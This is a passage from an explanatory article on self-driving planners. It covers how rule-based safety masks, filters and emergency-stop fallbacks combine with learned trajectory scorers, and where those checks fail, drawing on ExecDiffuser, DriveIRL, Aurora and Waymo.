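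The planner also enlarges other road users' outlines by up to 80 centimetres when its prediction is uncertain. The scorer handles everything else, including milder risks, progress and comfort. Adding the mask to the learned scorer reduced regret from 1.06 to 0.84, so the mask rejected more bad choices than good ones.

In 0.68 percent of planning cycles, the mask removed every candidate. The planner then starts an emergency stop with a target deceleration of 3 m/s² and a maximum of 6 m/s². The deceleration can change by at most 3 m/s² each second. Turning this fallback on raised the collision score from 99.73 to 100 and the overall score with reacting traffic from 86.84 to 87.11.

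The limit on how quickly braking builds up makes the stop smoother but longer. From 10 m/s, full braking at 6 m/s² would stop the car in 8.3 metres. With the limit, deceleration takes two seconds to rise from zero to 6 m/s², and the car needs about 17 metres to stop, so a pedestrian 15 metres ahead would still be in danger.

### What Aurora and Waymo say they do

Companies that operate driverless vehicles describe similar combinations, though their posts don't measure what the rules contribute. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, uses a "proposer" and a "ranker". In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) explains that the proposer generates only trajectories that a lorry can physically drive, and that the ranker has learned from expert drivers with the same maximum-entropy method as DriveIRL. Fixed rules called invariants apply to the ranking. For example, the lorry must not leave the roadway,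 and it must not avoid one collision by causing another.

Bagnell argues that written rules matter most in situations too rare to learn from, such as a car coming the wrong way on a motorway. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, also gives the example of a rule to stop at red lights. But he concedes that rules alone would fail, because nobody can write down when a gap between two cars is big enough for a lane change.

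In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a large model that produces structured outputs, such as objects and road features, alongside unnamed vectors. According to the post, the structured outputs let the system check its driving for correctness and safety while it drives, and a separate validation layer in the car verifies the trajectories. Waymo doesn't say whether this layer consists of written rules or what happens when a trajectory fails. It claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system rather than the checks alone.

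In the same post, Waymo argues for end-to-end training. Like Motional, it says components can pass on more information when they exchange learned vectors. Training can also use errors in the final trajectory to adjust every earlier layer, including perception, so the network learns to perceive what matters for driving. But Waymo's model keeps structured outputs, which the company says give it advantages over a pure end-to-end design.

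Urmson accepts part of this case and writes that systems that learn from data outperform hand-engineered ones as computing power grows. But he expects developers of pure end-to-end systems to eventually add code to the output, for instance to make the car stop fully at stop signs that human drivers roll through.

Aurora says it built and tested fully end-to-end planners itself. The company argues in *AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024) that they are hard to fix. If such a car fails to move off at a green light, engineers can only collect more data and retrain. If the system outputs its intermediate predictions, they can check whether it missed the light, misread its colour or wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red. Both companies are defending designs they sell, and neither post compares the alternatives on the same roads.

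### Where the checks fail

A filter can check a trajectory only against the objects that perception reports, so it can't protect a cyclist whom perception has missed. Suppose the scorer makes a dangerous choice in one of every 1,000 cycles. If the filter caught 99 percent of those choices, one in every 100,000 cycles would still have a dangerous choice that gets through. But if half of the dangerous choices involve an object that perception has missed, the filter can't catch that half, and the rate is at least one in 2,000 cycles.

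The filter also depends on predictions. In the worked example, holding speed is acceptable if the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 6.3 metres, and the ego vehicle hits it unless it brakes harder than the filter assumed. Pei and colleagues measured how much the predictions matter by changing only the forecasts behind their mask:

| Forecast | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Necessary emergency stops triggered |
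|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 4.8% | 3.2% | 66.7% |
| Neural network | 3.5% | 3.4% | 79.1% |
| Neural network with uncertainty | 2.7% | 4.0% | 87.6% |

The written mask works best when a neural network supplies its predictions, so an auditor who reads the mask's code has checked only part of how it works. Even with the best forecast, the planner missed about one in eight necessary emergency stops. At junctions with a blocked view, the rate of wrongly accepted candidates rose to 5.1 percent. Pei and colleagues state that the fallback does not guarantee safety.

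A pass-or-fail rule also ignores differences among the candidates that pass. ExecDiffuser's mask treats a time to collision of 1.1 seconds the same as one of ten seconds, so the scorer has to rank the second higher. DriveIRL's filter checks the distance to the vehicle ahead but not the room beside a cyclist. Waymo's post describes a burning vehicle on a road that is still physically clear, and a trajectory past it could satisfy both of ExecDiffuser's conditions.

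Adding rules or tightening thresholds makes more candidates fail. If the planner had to keep 1.5 metres from every cyclist, a cyclist who swerved towards the car could leave it with no acceptable candidate. The car would then make an emergency stop even if driving on slowly were safer. Pei and colleagues found that widening their planner's risk margin beyond its usual setting improved the time to collision but reduced progress and the overall score.

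Generating several candidates gives only limited protection against all of them failing the mask. In ExecDiffuser, 6.6 percent of candidates fail, and the planner generates 5.5 per cycle on average. If failures were independent, all candidates in a set of four would fail in about 0.002 percent of cycles. The planner actually has no passing candidate in 0.68 percent of cycles, so its candidates tend to fail together. The fallback therefore takes over mostly in difficult scenes, where an emergency stop may itself be risky.

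A good backup can also hide a bad scorer. In the cyclist case from the CW-Net road tests, only the backup systems prevented a crash, but a test that records only collisions would count the case as a success.

Engineers can look for such defects by testing the planner with the filter off, as Phan-Minh and colleagues did, and by recording how often the filter removes the top-scoring candidate. If that rate rises from 0.5 to 2 percent after an update, the scorer or the generator has probably got worse, even if collisions have not increased.
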